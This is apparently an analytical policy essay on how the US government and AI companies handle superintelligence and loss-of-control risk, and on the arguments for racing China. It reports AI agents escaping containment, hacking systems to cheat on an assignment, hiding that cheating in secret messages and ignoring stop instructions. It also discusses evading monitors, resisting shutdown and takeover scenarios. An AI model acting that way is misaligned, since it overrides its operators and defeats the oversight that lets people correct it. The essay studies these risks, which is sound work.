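Congress did pass a provision on AGI in December 2025, as a small part of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026. Trump signed the act on 18 December, and it is in force. The provision, Section 1535, required the secretary of defense to create an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026, led by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

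The committee must write a policy for the "evaluation, adoption, governance, and risk mitigation" of AI more advanced than any that exists, including AGI. It must also study what America's adversaries are doing and forecast how such systems might develop. Its report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027.

This is the first of these laws and plans to require a government body to prepare for AGI as something other than a goal to reach first. But Congress did not define loss of control or give the committee power to stop a project. "Risk mitigation" could mean preparing for a system that resists shutdown, or only for one that gives bad targeting advice. Pentagon leaders can decide how much attention each risk gets.

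Of three examples from Congress, the only one that became law describes the risk most vaguely. At a hearing, Tokuda asked about loss of control by any nation, and Hawley and Blumenthal defined loss of control in a bill that has not passed. The law, a defense bill, refers to risk mitigation. Its drafters may have chosen a euphemism because a defense bill needs votes from members who would find "loss of control" alarmist. A simpler explanation is that only a few members worry about loss of control and the rest had no reason to add it. Three examples are too few to decide between these explanations.

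### The Accord of September 2026

By autumn 2026, the White House had a reason to speak more plainly. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that models had got out of their test environments. Some technology executives were suggesting that the industry slow down or risk losing control, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). On 29 September, Trump and representatives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

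The main text is about a page long. The companies agreed to four layers of controls:

- Each company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and ensures that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
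- An independent outside auditor or evaluator also checks the controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives the reports.

None of the four layers mentions loss of control by name. But the companies promised to watch for cases where their own models hack into systems they were never meant to touch, and a model that does this is acting on its own. The Action Plan had called for CAISI to look for malicious behavior mainly in foreign models. The Accord also says companies must monitor something it calls "alignment."

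The Accord's grade depends on what the phrase about hacking means. If it describes AI escaping control, the grade is "acted on", because the companies attached monitoring and an audit to it. That would match the grade for Biden's memorandum, which used similarly indirect words. If the phrase is a promise to prevent embarrassing security incidents, the grade is "translated". The second reading is slightly better supported, because the Accord doesn't mention models that resist correction, and in the opening declaration the signers promise to develop AI "in a way that builds trust with customers and the public". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the signing that "safety is how trust is earned". The Action Plan had similarly linked control to adoption.

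The four layers give no one new power to halt a model. Suppose an outside auditor found that a model had been hiding some of its actions from the company's monitors. The auditor would report this to the board committee, which would have to ensure that the company fixed it. But the company could keep the model running while fixing the problem, and neither the auditor nor the government could order it to stop. The company's executives could shut the model down at any time, as they could before the Accord, unless the model prevented them.

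The delegation explanation predicts an agreement much like this one. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised "tremendous self-policing". Sacks, who still advised Trump although Fortune had called him the former AI czar in June, said the companies were "accepting responsibility". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance celebrated the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. That is a change from Paris, where he had been suspicious of large companies that asked for safety rules. He may have seen no contradiction, because voluntary promises do not burden smaller competitors as regulation might.

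Delegation is a weaker policy if the companies ignore their own staff. On the day the Accord was signed, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began to hack outside systems. The Accord's internal teams and board committees are meant to make such warnings harder to dismiss. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the Accord but called it only "a start".

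If the documents say little because the danger seemed distant, the government would be expected to take over more of the work as the danger came closer. There are some signs of this. The signers said it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. In early October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Its members include Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent.

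According to Mascellino, the companies also promised to meet regularly to work out common safety standards. Those standards will be a better test than the Accord itself, because they will have to define what counts as a failure. The grade will be "acted on" if they count a model evading monitoring or resisting shutdown as a failure and require the company to take it offline, and "translated" if they cover only ordinary cybersecurity.

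Anthropic was blunter with investors than the US government was with the public. Basu notes that the company's leaked prospectus for a stock market listing warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A company that sells shares can face lawsuits for hiding a serious risk, but nobody can sue the White House for leaving one out of a plan. What a document says about risk may therefore depend as much on who can punish its drafters as on what they believe.

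### Where the statements cannot decide

The evidence is clearest for Sacks, who said publicly that he did not believe the main predictions of doom, and for the administration in 2026, when it delegated in practice. It is much weaker for the 2025 Action Plan as a whole. Kratsios signed the plan and wanted to talk about opportunity, which fits any of the four explanations. Rubio, the third signatory, could have had a different reason.

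It is also unclear which explanation fits Vance. His answer in Rome makes complete disbelief in the risk unlikely, but it does not show whether he thought the risk was 1 percent or 30. Fear of China could easily have outweighed a 1 percent risk. His support for the race is much harder to understand if he thought the risk was 30 percent, and in that case he might have had political reasons to keep quiet.

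A fifth explanation, that nobody worked through the question, is the most plausible one for the Commission. Kuiken did not dismiss the risk when Axios asked about it, and neither the Commission's definition of AGI nor the errors in its chapter suggest careful thought. But an interview three months after the report cannot establish what 12 commissioners had discussed in private.

Earlier drafts of the Action Plan would help most, along with any agency comments asking to add or remove a sentence on loss of control. Under the Presidential Records Act, the public can start requesting a president's records five years after the president leaves office. If Trump serves out his term, that will be in January 2034.

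## The argument for winning the race, premise by premise

The case for winning the race to superintelligence needs four premises:

1. Superintelligence will give whoever has it a decisive advantage.
2. China will build it if America does not.
3. Whoever builds it will control it.
4. American control would be much better than Chinese control.

If all four are true, America should get there first.

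Officials gave reasons of varying strength for three of the premises. The Action Plan's case for having the largest AI ecosystem is a mild form of premise 1, but the Commission never explained what having AGI first would do for the country. The Commission's evidence of Chinese spending on chips and AI gives some support to premise 2. It made its best case for premise 4, by describing Chinese surveillance and ambitions.

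Nobody in government defended premise 3. The Commission assumed it when writing of "acquiring" AGI, and Kuiken answered with premise 4 when Axios asked about premise 3. The White House was mainly concerned that poorly understood AI is hard to use.

Aschenbrenner had already made a better argument for premise 3. He argued that a country that is well ahead can stop to make its AI safe before a rival catches up.

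### Aschenbrenner's version

Aschenbrenner had spent a year at OpenAI working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. In *Situational Awareness*, he uses the 1991 Gulf War to support premise 1. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in numbers but had far more advanced weapons. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000.

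Aschenbrenner expects billions of AI scientists to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. A lead of one to three years could then give as large a military advantage as the coalition had over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. He thinks this lead would overcome even nuclear weapons, because better sensors could find submarines and swarms of tiny drones could disable missiles before launch.

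On premise 2, he thought in 2024 that China had not yet recognized the importance of AGI but could catch up fast once it did. It could make adequate chips, and in a decade it had added about as much generating capacity as the whole United States has. It could also steal the algorithms, or a finished model, from poorly guarded American companies. He concluded that America should plan for an all-out Chinese effort, but China's ability to mount one is not evidence that it was doing so.

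Aschenbrenner bases premise 4 on the need to be able to correct mistakes. Coups and revolts have threatened every dictator so far, but a dictator with superintelligence could rely on robot soldiers and police that never disobey. He writes that he does not know what the right values are, so he wants people to remain able to disagree about them.

Aschenbrenner devotes a chapter, *IIIc. Superalignment*, to premise 3. He says the problem of controlling AI much smarter than people is unsolved but solvable. Developers shape a model's behavior largely by having people rate its outputs, and this stops working once people cannot judge those outputs. He imagines a model that writes a million lines of code in a programming language it has invented. A person asked to check the code for hidden security flaws could not tell whether it had any.

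In his plan, researchers first align systems that are only somewhat smarter than people. They use other AI models to point out suspicious lines of code, and they examine a model's internals with tools that detect lying. They hope that a model trained to be honest about things people can check will stay honest about things people can't. Then they set millions of copies of these systems to work on aligning the next, smarter generation. They keep the systems on isolated computers and monitor them in case alignment fails.

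Aschenbrenner gives the first stage "a pretty reasonable shot" and finds the second frightening. AI might go from roughly human level to vastly superhuman in less than a year, and researchers would have to decide whether to trust their AI assistants on safety. They might need to pause for six months partway through, or move much of their computing power from making AI smarter to making it safe.

With a two-year lead over China, they would have time to do this. With a two-month lead, Aschenbrenner writes, America would have "no margin at all for safety" and would almost certainly race on. Even a narrow win might then be a disaster. He thinks a treaty is fanciful while the race is undecided, since either side could gain everything by secretly breaking it. But once China could see that it had lost, America would offer it a deal. China would get a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise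 of noninterference in return for accepting limits on who may build such systems and how.

Aschenbrenner therefore holds a weaker version of premise 3, that the builder can control superintelligence if it has a long lead and uses part of it well. This version is much easier to defend, but it means that building superintelligence first is not enough, because a two-month win would still be the kind of close race he warns against.

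### Gladstone AI's superintelligence project

In April 2025, Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI published *America's Superintelligence Project*, a study of how the government could run a superintelligence project (Harris and Harris, 2025). They interviewed more than 100 specialists over a year, including AI researchers, former spies and special forces operators. They describe control as one of the main problems such a project would have to solve.

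One example is a hacking test that OpenAI gave its model o1-preview. The model had to retrieve a piece of text from a software container, a sealed-off environment for running a program, but a bug kept the container from starting. The model scanned the network, found an interface that the testers had left open by mistake, and used the interface to start a new container that printed the text. Nobody had told it to do this, though it was still pursuing the goal its testers had set.

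Harris and Harris also report that alignment researchers typically put the chance of losing control of a superintelligence at 10 to 80 percent, and rarely lower. These figures come from conversations with 12 current or former researchers at leading AI companies, so they are a poor guide to opinion in the field, let alone to the true risk. Researchers with a financial stake in the companies gave much the same answers as those without. This counts a little against Vance's suspicion that companies talk up the danger to get rules that suit them.

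The study earns the grade "acted on", because it recommends:

- a full-time official for AI control who has some authority over development and reports directly to the project's leaders
- legal protection for researchers who contradict their bosses about safety
- a dedicated budget of staff and computing power for control research
- the ability to halt development if the evidence shows that controlling a superintelligence would be too difficult

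Harris and Harris are gloomier than Aschenbrenner about the American lead. They believe that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company, and that until this changes, "there is no lead for us to lose". They would therefore delay China's progress and secure the American companies before working toward superintelligence. Since nobody knows how long it will take to learn to control superintelligence, they want to extend the lead "by any means necessary". They admit that this could escalate, possibly to war. Much of the passage on how to delay China is blacked out.

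They also want much better intelligence about Chinese AI, partly because it might let America choose not to build superintelligence if control looked hopeless and China was not close. Neither the Commission nor the White House had mentioned this possibility.

Harris and Harris are still optimistic that people can solve control well enough for such a project. They offer little support for this beyond the quality of the people working on the problem. Their summary of the companies' best plans consists of things the companies hope will happen, several of which would need major breakthroughs.

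### What a lead can buy

Suppose an American project is ready to build superintelligence, and China will reach the same point in 12 months whatever America does. If the Americans spend six months on safety first, they will still be six months ahead when they resume.

The same plan fails with a three-month lead, because China would catch up halfway through the six months of safety work and be three months ahead by the end. The Americans could stop after three months, with half the work done and no lead left, or skip the work, as Aschenbrenner expects they would.

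Even the 12-month lead would not give the Americans a full 12 months for safety, because any time used for safety would reduce the advantage described in premise 1. If a country needs to be three months ahead to dominate its rival, a 12-month lead leaves nine months for safety, but it leaves no time if the country needs to be a full year ahead.

The example also assumes that six months of safety work is enough and that China learns nothing from the Americans in the meantime. A pause gives spies six more months to copy the research, and if they succeed, the United States loses its lead.

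Estimates of the real lead vary widely. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, wrote in November 2025 that America had about ten times as much computing power as China, which he equated to a lead of one to two years. Comparisons of released models give a shorter lead. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models took to match closed models' scores. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites a similar comparison by the research group Epoch AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives a looser estimate that compares American companies with Chinese models directly.

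| Source | What it compares | American or closed-model lead |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander, November 2025 | American and Chinese computing power | 1 to 2 years |
| Epoch AI, cited by Mozilla, September 2026 | Closed and open-weight models | About 4 months on average |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Leading American companies and Chinese models | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Closed models and China's open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

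Raschka's figure is almost exactly the three-month lead in the example. But it measures the gap between released models, whereas lead time is how long the front-runner could pause before its nearest rival caught up. Both American and Chinese companies may have stronger models that they have not released. Chinese developers can also train on the outputs of American models, so they might progress more slowly if the Americans stopped releasing better ones.

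Computing power is a better guide to what each country could build next. It would matter even more once AI did most AI research, since every automated researcher needs chips. Harris and Harris add that a country with more chips might get better results from a model than the thieves who stole it. But computing power is only an advantage if a country uses it well, and stolen research could make up for some of the difference.

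Alexander used his estimate to argue that safety rules would shorten America's lead only slightly. He thought the rules under discussion in 2025 would add 1 or 2 percent to the cost of training, so America could train a model about 9.8 times as big as China's best instead of ten times. If each doubling of computing power adds the same amount of time to the lead, a 2 percent increase in cost shortens it by three to six days. Alexander also cited a projection that selling advanced chips to China would cut the American advantage in computing power to about twofold. By the same arithmetic, that would leave a lead of four to seven months. He noted that Sacks opposed safety rules but wanted to loosen the limits on chip sales.

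All these figures compare countries or types of model, but in America companies decide whether to pause. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Even if America were a year ahead of China, a company that paused for six months would probably lose its place to an American competitor. To use the national lead, somebody would have to get all the leading American companies to pause together.

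### Whether there is anything to win

Alexander had earlier questioned whether AI is a race at all. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, he compares it to electricity and the car, which made Thomas Edison and Henry Ford rich but did not change the balance of power. Every developed country now has both technologies. He thinks AI would be different only if it improved itself so fast that China could be six months ahead in the evening and have starships the next morning. But then developers would have no chance to fix a system's faults before it became vastly more powerful, so the speed that premise 1 requires would make premise 3 false.

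One reply draws on the Gulf War, which the coalition won decisively with a fairly ordinary technological lead. Similarly, AI might advance fast enough for a one-year lead to be decisive but slowly enough for developers to test each new system. However, Aschenbrenner himself thinks the most dangerous stretch could take less than a year.

Alexander was skeptical of a very fast takeoff when he wrote the essay, because chips were often the limiting factor. By July 2026, many people in the industry were more worried. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, warned of a real risk that AI progress would accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the results.

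In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern asks supporters of the race to explain what America would do after winning. In Gwern's scenario, America gets AGI a year before China, which then knows that it can be done, has some idea how, and starts a crash program of its own. America could use the year to hack Chinese AI projects, seek approval for air strikes, share the technology, or simply enjoy the economic growth until China caught up.

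The United States had a similar choice after 1945, during its four-year nuclear monopoly. It might have kept the monopoly by attacking the Soviet Union, as the mathematician John von Neumann wanted, but Gwern thinks this was never going to happen.

Aschenbrenner's proposed deal answers Gwern. But China would accept it only if it believed that America would otherwise use its advantage, and Gwern expects governments to put off hard decisions and choose something easier. Harris and Harris suggest AI-powered "denial capabilities" to stabilize the situation, but they redacted the details, so readers cannot tell whether this would work. Neither the Commission nor the White House said what America should do once it had won, although the question was less pressing for the White House, which wanted a lasting lead in exports and adoption.

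### What China wants

Alexander's 2025 essay describes China's strategy as "fast follow", in which China accepts being a year or two behind in AI models for about a decade while it builds up its chip industry. Meanwhile, it copies what it can and tries to put AI into robots, drones and factories sooner than America does. Alexander argues that Chinese leaders would be less relaxed about the gap if they expected superintelligence. Most of his account comes from private conversations, so it is hard to check. But it fits with China's reluctance to buy Nvidia's H200 chips after Washington allowed their sale, since a government in a desperate race would probably have taken them.

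Harris and Harris believe the race has already begun. They point to a Chinese plan announced in January 2025 to invest 1 trillion yuan in AI infrastructure. They value this at $275 billion after adjusting for lower Chinese prices, about twice its value at the ordinary exchange rate. They also cite reports that DeepSeek had collected some employees' passports to stop them from traveling abroad. This is good evidence that China considers AI strategically important and wants to protect its secrets, but a country trying only to follow the leader closely would do the same.

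Premise 2 may still be true in a weaker form. If superintelligence is possible, a country that stays a year or two behind will presumably build it eventually. But if China relies on copying American work, it would have less to copy if the United States slowed down. American restraint would then delay Chinese superintelligence too, and an American sprint would bring it closer.

Aschenbrenner would reply that Chinese leaders will start racing anyway once they see what AI can do. He may be right, but they might see it sooner if America launched a crash program. Harris and Harris expect that China would know about an American project from the start, because nobody could hide a data center that used so much power.

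### Whose control would be better

Harris and Harris defend premise 4, which seems the safest of the four, but they also give a reason to doubt it. They prefer an American project because it could have checks and balances, which they think a Chinese one never would. Yet they also think the usual checks on power "simply fall apart in the face of superintelligence". They worry that a political appointee on a four-year term could become more powerful than any leader in history.

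Their remedy is to set up strong oversight before the project needs it. Premise 4 is convincing for an American project with working oversight, but less so for the Commission's proposal, which attached no oversight conditions.

In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Alexander doubts that it would matter much which leader controlled an aligned superintelligence. He argues that Xi Jinping put Uyghurs in camps because he feared a revolt, and nobody could revolt against a ruler with a superintelligence. He adds that there would be so much wealth that any leader who was not a sadist could let everyone enjoy it.

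Aschenbrenner also expects revolt to become impossible, but he fears this could make a dictator's rule permanent. His argument is better, since rulers persecute people for reasons other than fear, and their victims would have no way to remove them. Alexander seems to have moved closer to this view, writing in 2025 that anyone who appreciates the potential of superintelligence will naturally be reluctant to let dictators have it.

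### Whether time makes AI safer

A lead helps with premise 3 only if researchers can use the extra months to make AI easier to control. In Aschenbrenner's plan, AI systems would do most of this research. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sees "a real shot" at automating it safely. He is most optimistic about research that people can check with experiments or formal methods, and thinks this work could help people automate the rest.

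*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, provides some evidence for the first part. AI agents looked for ways to reduce ten known problems in AI models, such as deception and flattery, and the best methods reduced them significantly. But public tests for these problems already existed, so the agents could measure their progress. They would have no such test for whether a superintelligence will stay obedient once it is powerful enough to resist.

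Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute warn that this kind of plan could go badly wrong even if the AIs doing the safety research were not trying to deceive anyone. The AIs could still produce convincing but "catastrophically misleading" safety assessments (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026, *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*). In the worked example, the Americans might finish their six months, read a reassuring report and build a system they could not control.

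A year may also be far too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that many years of slowdown would be needed to make the risk very small. If so, neither lead in the example would be enough, and America would probably need an agreement with China. Lifland, who works on forecasts at the AI Futures Project, wants America to pause AI research and try to negotiate that agreement. If China insisted on racing, Lifland would have America resume as slowly as it could without losing.

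Amodei is more hopeful about short delays. His September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Nobody knows how long the work will take, so a long lead is desirable but unwise to count on.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Even a long lead does not improve safety unless the leader is willing to use it for safety work. In 2024, Aschenbrenner wrote that no AI company had shown much willingness to make significant sacrifices for safety. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced an apparent sacrifice of this kind. Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first main stage of training, by at least six weeks, until January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

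Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. If Anthropic was 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese developers, six weeks was roughly an eighth to a quarter of its lead.

But Anthropic did not stop its other research, so the delay probably set its progress back by much less than six weeks. Lifland reports that the AI Futures Project's model gives a median estimate of two to three days for the resulting delay in dangerous capabilities, which is probably slightly too low.

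Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to make future models more capable. This could matter more. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used a version of the same forecasting model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Even the 60-day wait that Amodei proposed for the whole industry would delay it by only about four months, because researchers could keep using the previous model, which would be only slightly worse.

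*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometers an hour to 85 instead of stopping. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether the pause was just a normal gap between training runs. Another commenter thought an employee would probably speak out if the pause were a cover for racing ahead.

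Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to Anthropic's wider strategy. Anthropic wants to lead so that it can encourage other companies to be responsible, but Mowshowitz thinks this also encourages them to race. Amodei still opposes a full stop, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", which is close to premises 2 and 4. Unlike the Commission, he argues for premise 3, and he says that Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely.

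The delay is some evidence that a leader will voluntarily make a sacrifice for safety. But the lead-time argument depends on a leader giving up months of progress, and Anthropic seems to have given up days. Its competitors were also free to carry on. A national project could remove the pressure from domestic competitors by making all the American companies pause together, which is a better argument for such a project than any the Commission gave. The pressure from China would remain, and the people deciding whether to pause would work for a government whose goal was to win the race.

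## The argument that it does not matter who builds superintelligence

Yudkowsky and Soares think that nobody who builds a superintelligence with today's methods will control it, so they consider a government's fear of coming second to China misplaced.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues, roughly, that developers train AI systems without designing their inner workings, and that training does not reliably produce the goals they want. It argues that a superintelligence with other goals would defeat humanity, and that humanity would not get a second try. The book concludes that an American superintelligence would be as deadly as a Chinese one, because none of this depends on the builder's nationality.

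Few people in the field dispute that developers grow AI. Most of the disagreement is about what follows from it.

### Grown, not designed

Engineers understand very well how training adjusts a model's internal numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, but much less well why the resulting numbers produce a particular answer. Yudkowsky and Soares compare them to biologists who can read a person's DNA but cannot tell from it what the person will think.

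Researchers have had some success in learning to read the numbers, but one of them, Max Tegmark, has given up. Tegmark, an MIT physicist who organized an early conference on the subject, spoke at a panel that Senator Sanders held on Capitol Hill in late April 2026. He said that people are "much closer to building stuff we could lose control over" than to understanding it. Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* has the transcript. Tegmark's view is one researcher's judgment, and DARPA is working on the opposite assumption.

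People can also control things they do not understand. They bred obedient dogs thousands of years before anyone knew about neurons. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that breeders were able to make mistakes for thousands of years because dogs could not outwit them. This is fair, but it assumes that mistakes with AI would be fatal, which Yudkowsky and Soares still have to show.

### What training produces

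Yudkowsky and Soares rely heavily on a comparison with evolution. Natural selection favored humans who passed on their genes, but it gave them a taste for sugar and an interest in sex rather than a desire to pass on their genes. These had much the same effect until people invented artificial sweeteners and contraception, which satisfy the desires without helping to pass on genes. Similarly, developers who train an AI to be helpful might get one that wants something else, which happened to coincide with being helpful during training.

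In a short September 2025 review of the book, the philosopher Will MacAskill considered this comparison a weak guide to AI because evolution had no plan, whereas developers choose their training examples, test a model in many situations and retrain it if they dislike the result. He added that today's models know a great deal about what people value and usually do what users ask.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a system can know what people want without wanting it itself. A system with other goals would also have a reason to behave well while it was weak, so good behavior in tests proves little. But this reply makes their view hard to refute, because it treats bad behavior as evidence for the view and good behavior as almost no evidence against it. Evidence from inside the models could settle the matter, but the problem of detecting misaligned goals appears to be unsolved. At the April panel,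 David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, said he had asked a workshop full of researchers whether anyone had solved it, and nobody raised a hand.

The OpenAI incident of July 2026 is probably the best evidence so far for this part of the argument. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face to find answers for an assignment. They tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, says that the agents exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach.

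So a model can know what people want and do something else, as Yudkowsky and Soares predicted. But the agents were only trying to get the answers to their assignment, which is close to what developers train models to do. This looks like ordinary goal misspecification. A model that secretly pursued an unintended goal for a long time would be much stronger evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares's view.

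An AI agent can disobey instructions without having misaligned goals. Krueger also told the panel about a Meta researcher who asked an agent to clean up an inbox. The agent began deleting all the emails and continued despite repeated messages to stop. It may simply have handled its instructions badly.

In an August 2026 Anthropic study, by contrast, AI agents reduced ten known alignment failures. This result is more encouraging than Yudkowsky and Soares's book would suggest, though they would say that the dangerous faults are the ones nobody can measure yet.

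### Whether humanity would lose

An AI could be dangerous to people without hating them. Tegmark credits the researcher Steve Omohundro with predicting almost 20 years ago that a smart enough AI with any goal will try to avoid being shut down too early, since it could not achieve the goal afterward. Energy and raw materials are also useful for nearly any goal, so an AI could compete for them with people, who use a lot of both.

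The middle of the book is a story about a fictional AI called Sable, which escapes from its developer, gets people to work for it and eventually releases an engineered disease. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that it would happen this way. They argue that you can be sure a chess program will beat you without being able to predict its moves.

The chess comparison favors the AI because both players start with the same pieces. Even the best program can lose to a decent player if it starts without most of its pieces. In the real world, people start with all the power stations, factories and laboratories. A superintelligence would have to run experiments and build things, which would take time however intelligent it was. Several AIs might also keep one another in check, as in Sacks's balance of power. MacAskill adds that an AI whose goals are slightly wrong might find it safer to cooperate with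 people than to fight them.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI could pay or persuade people to build things for it, and that several superintelligences could make a deal that leaves people out. The point about paying people is more convincing, since AI agents can already hire people and buy things online. Humanity's head start also shrinks as companies and governments put AI in charge of more of their equipment, which the Action Plan urged them to do quickly. These answers show that humanity could lose, but the book's title is true only if it would.

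### One try

Engineers usually learn from failure. When a bridge collapses, they study the cause and build the next one differently. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this method does not work for superintelligence, because the first serious failure would kill the people who needed to learn from it. They compare the problem to launching a space probe to Mars. Engineers can test every part on the ground, but they cannot repair a part that breaks on the way.

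Clara Collier, editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, objected in a 2025 review that this argument depends on AI improving in a sudden leap, an assumption the book does little to defend. She argued that if progress is gradual, researchers will see many small failures before a fatal one becomes possible. The OpenAI incident is consistent with her view, since people stopped the agents and could read what they had written to each other.

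Yudkowsky and Soares reply that even gradual progress must at some point produce the first AI that could defeat humanity. Everything researchers have learned by then will come from AIs that could not, and that may have behaved well for that reason. This is true, but it matters how much more capable the new AI is than the ones before it. Engineers nearly always succeed when they build a bridge slightly longer than any before it, even though that bridge is also the first of its kind.

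How much protection small failures offer also depends on how people respond to them. Sanders's office notes that Meta said it would "stop development" and OpenAI that it would "halt further development" if their technology outgrew their ability to operate it safely, and that Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. The office says none of the three had taken meaningful steps to back up these commitments. Anthropic has since delayed a training run, and says no incident prompted the delay. If AI soon does most AI research, a large failure could also follow a small one very quickly.

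### A strong claim and a weaker one

Even if everything so far is right, the builder's nationality would matter if one country were more willing to wait until people understood AI much better. Chinese and American companies train their models in much the same way, so neither has an obvious advantage in controlling a superintelligence. But Yudkowsky and Soares limit their prediction to methods like today's, and a builder who waited for that better understanding might survive.

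Zeng Yi, who leads an AI safety institute in Beijing, gave the panel another reason to think the builder could matter. The institute sorted AI safety threats into 94 classes and found that every one had a counterpart in human behavior. Zeng calls AI "a mirror" and believes a future superintelligence could learn to be extremely altruistic if people set a better example. If AI learns its values from people, it matters which people it learns from. Zeng does not draw this conclusion, though, and wants everyone to stop working on superintelligence for now.

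The strong version of this argument is that it makes no difference who builds superintelligence. The weaker version is that who builds it matters less than whether anyone does.

| Step in the argument | What the strong claim needs | What the weaker claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| Developers grow AI without understanding it | True of every builder | Useful as a reason to doubt that they can control it |
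| Training misses the intended goals | Practically certain | Fairly likely |
| A superintelligence with other goals would win | Practically certain | Fairly likely |
| There is no second try | Practically certain | Fairly likely |
| All builders face the same danger | True | Not needed |

The strong claim is very hard to establish because all three middle steps must hold. If each has an 80 percent chance of holding given the earlier ones, the chance that all three hold is only about 50 percent. In the other half of cases, somebody might stay in control, and it would then matter a great deal who did.

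Many people who share the book's worry do not go as far as its title. Tegmark put the chance that completely unregulated AI would end civilization at a lot more than 20 percent. Krueger put the risk above 50 percent if nobody does anything, and said that even then disaster was "not guaranteed". These numbers are informed guesses, but they support the weaker claim that disaster is a serious risk and contradict the title's claim that it is certain.

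The distinction also explains why people who agree that superintelligence would be enormously powerful disagree about China. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Alexander writes that the more important you think AI will be, the more important it is for the free world to get it first. This follows only if somebody controls the AI. Bayesian Investor's *Beating China to ASI* (2025), a blog post on who would benefit from an American win, mentions that AI might kill everyone whoever wins, then sets the possibility aside. That is reasonable for a blog post, because if extinction is certain, the winner does not matter. A government cannot set it aside so easily, since it has to choose a policy before it knows whether control is possible. The worse a Chinese victory would be, the more risk of losing control a government could justify in order to win.

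### An off switch for AI

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the race everywhere. In the book, they propose that countries agree to put all powerful AI chips under international monitoring. They suggest that nobody be allowed to own more than about eight of the best chips of 2024 without inspectors watching. Publishing research on more efficient AI methods would also become illegal. If a country refused and built a large data center, other countries would have to be ready to destroy the data center as a last resort, even at the risk of war.

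Their organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had published a more detailed case that May in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025). Under its plan, governments would first build an "Off Switch", the technology, laws and institutions they need to stop dangerous AI development whenever they decide to. They would later use it for a "Halt", a worldwide moratorium that would last until researchers had good reason to think they could continue safely, which might take decades.

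An off switch for AI development is much easier to support than a halt, because even a government that considers loss of control unlikely might want to be able to stop development in an emergency. Barnett and Scher argue that an off switch would also help against terrorism and instability between countries.

Barnett and Scher compare this plan with three alternatives, using their own ratings. In a US National Project, the government races to build advanced AI and uses it to control AI development worldwide, much as Aschenbrenner imagined. Under a Light-Touch approach, companies keep developing AI with little government interference. Under the Threat of Sabotage, countries slow each other down by threatening to wreck rival projects.

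| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

"Bad lock-in" means the world gets stuck with something harmful, such as a permanent global dictatorship. The halt does worst on this measure, perhaps because somebody has to enforce it. An authority that can inspect every large data center on Earth has a lot of power, and the book says little about how to limit that power.

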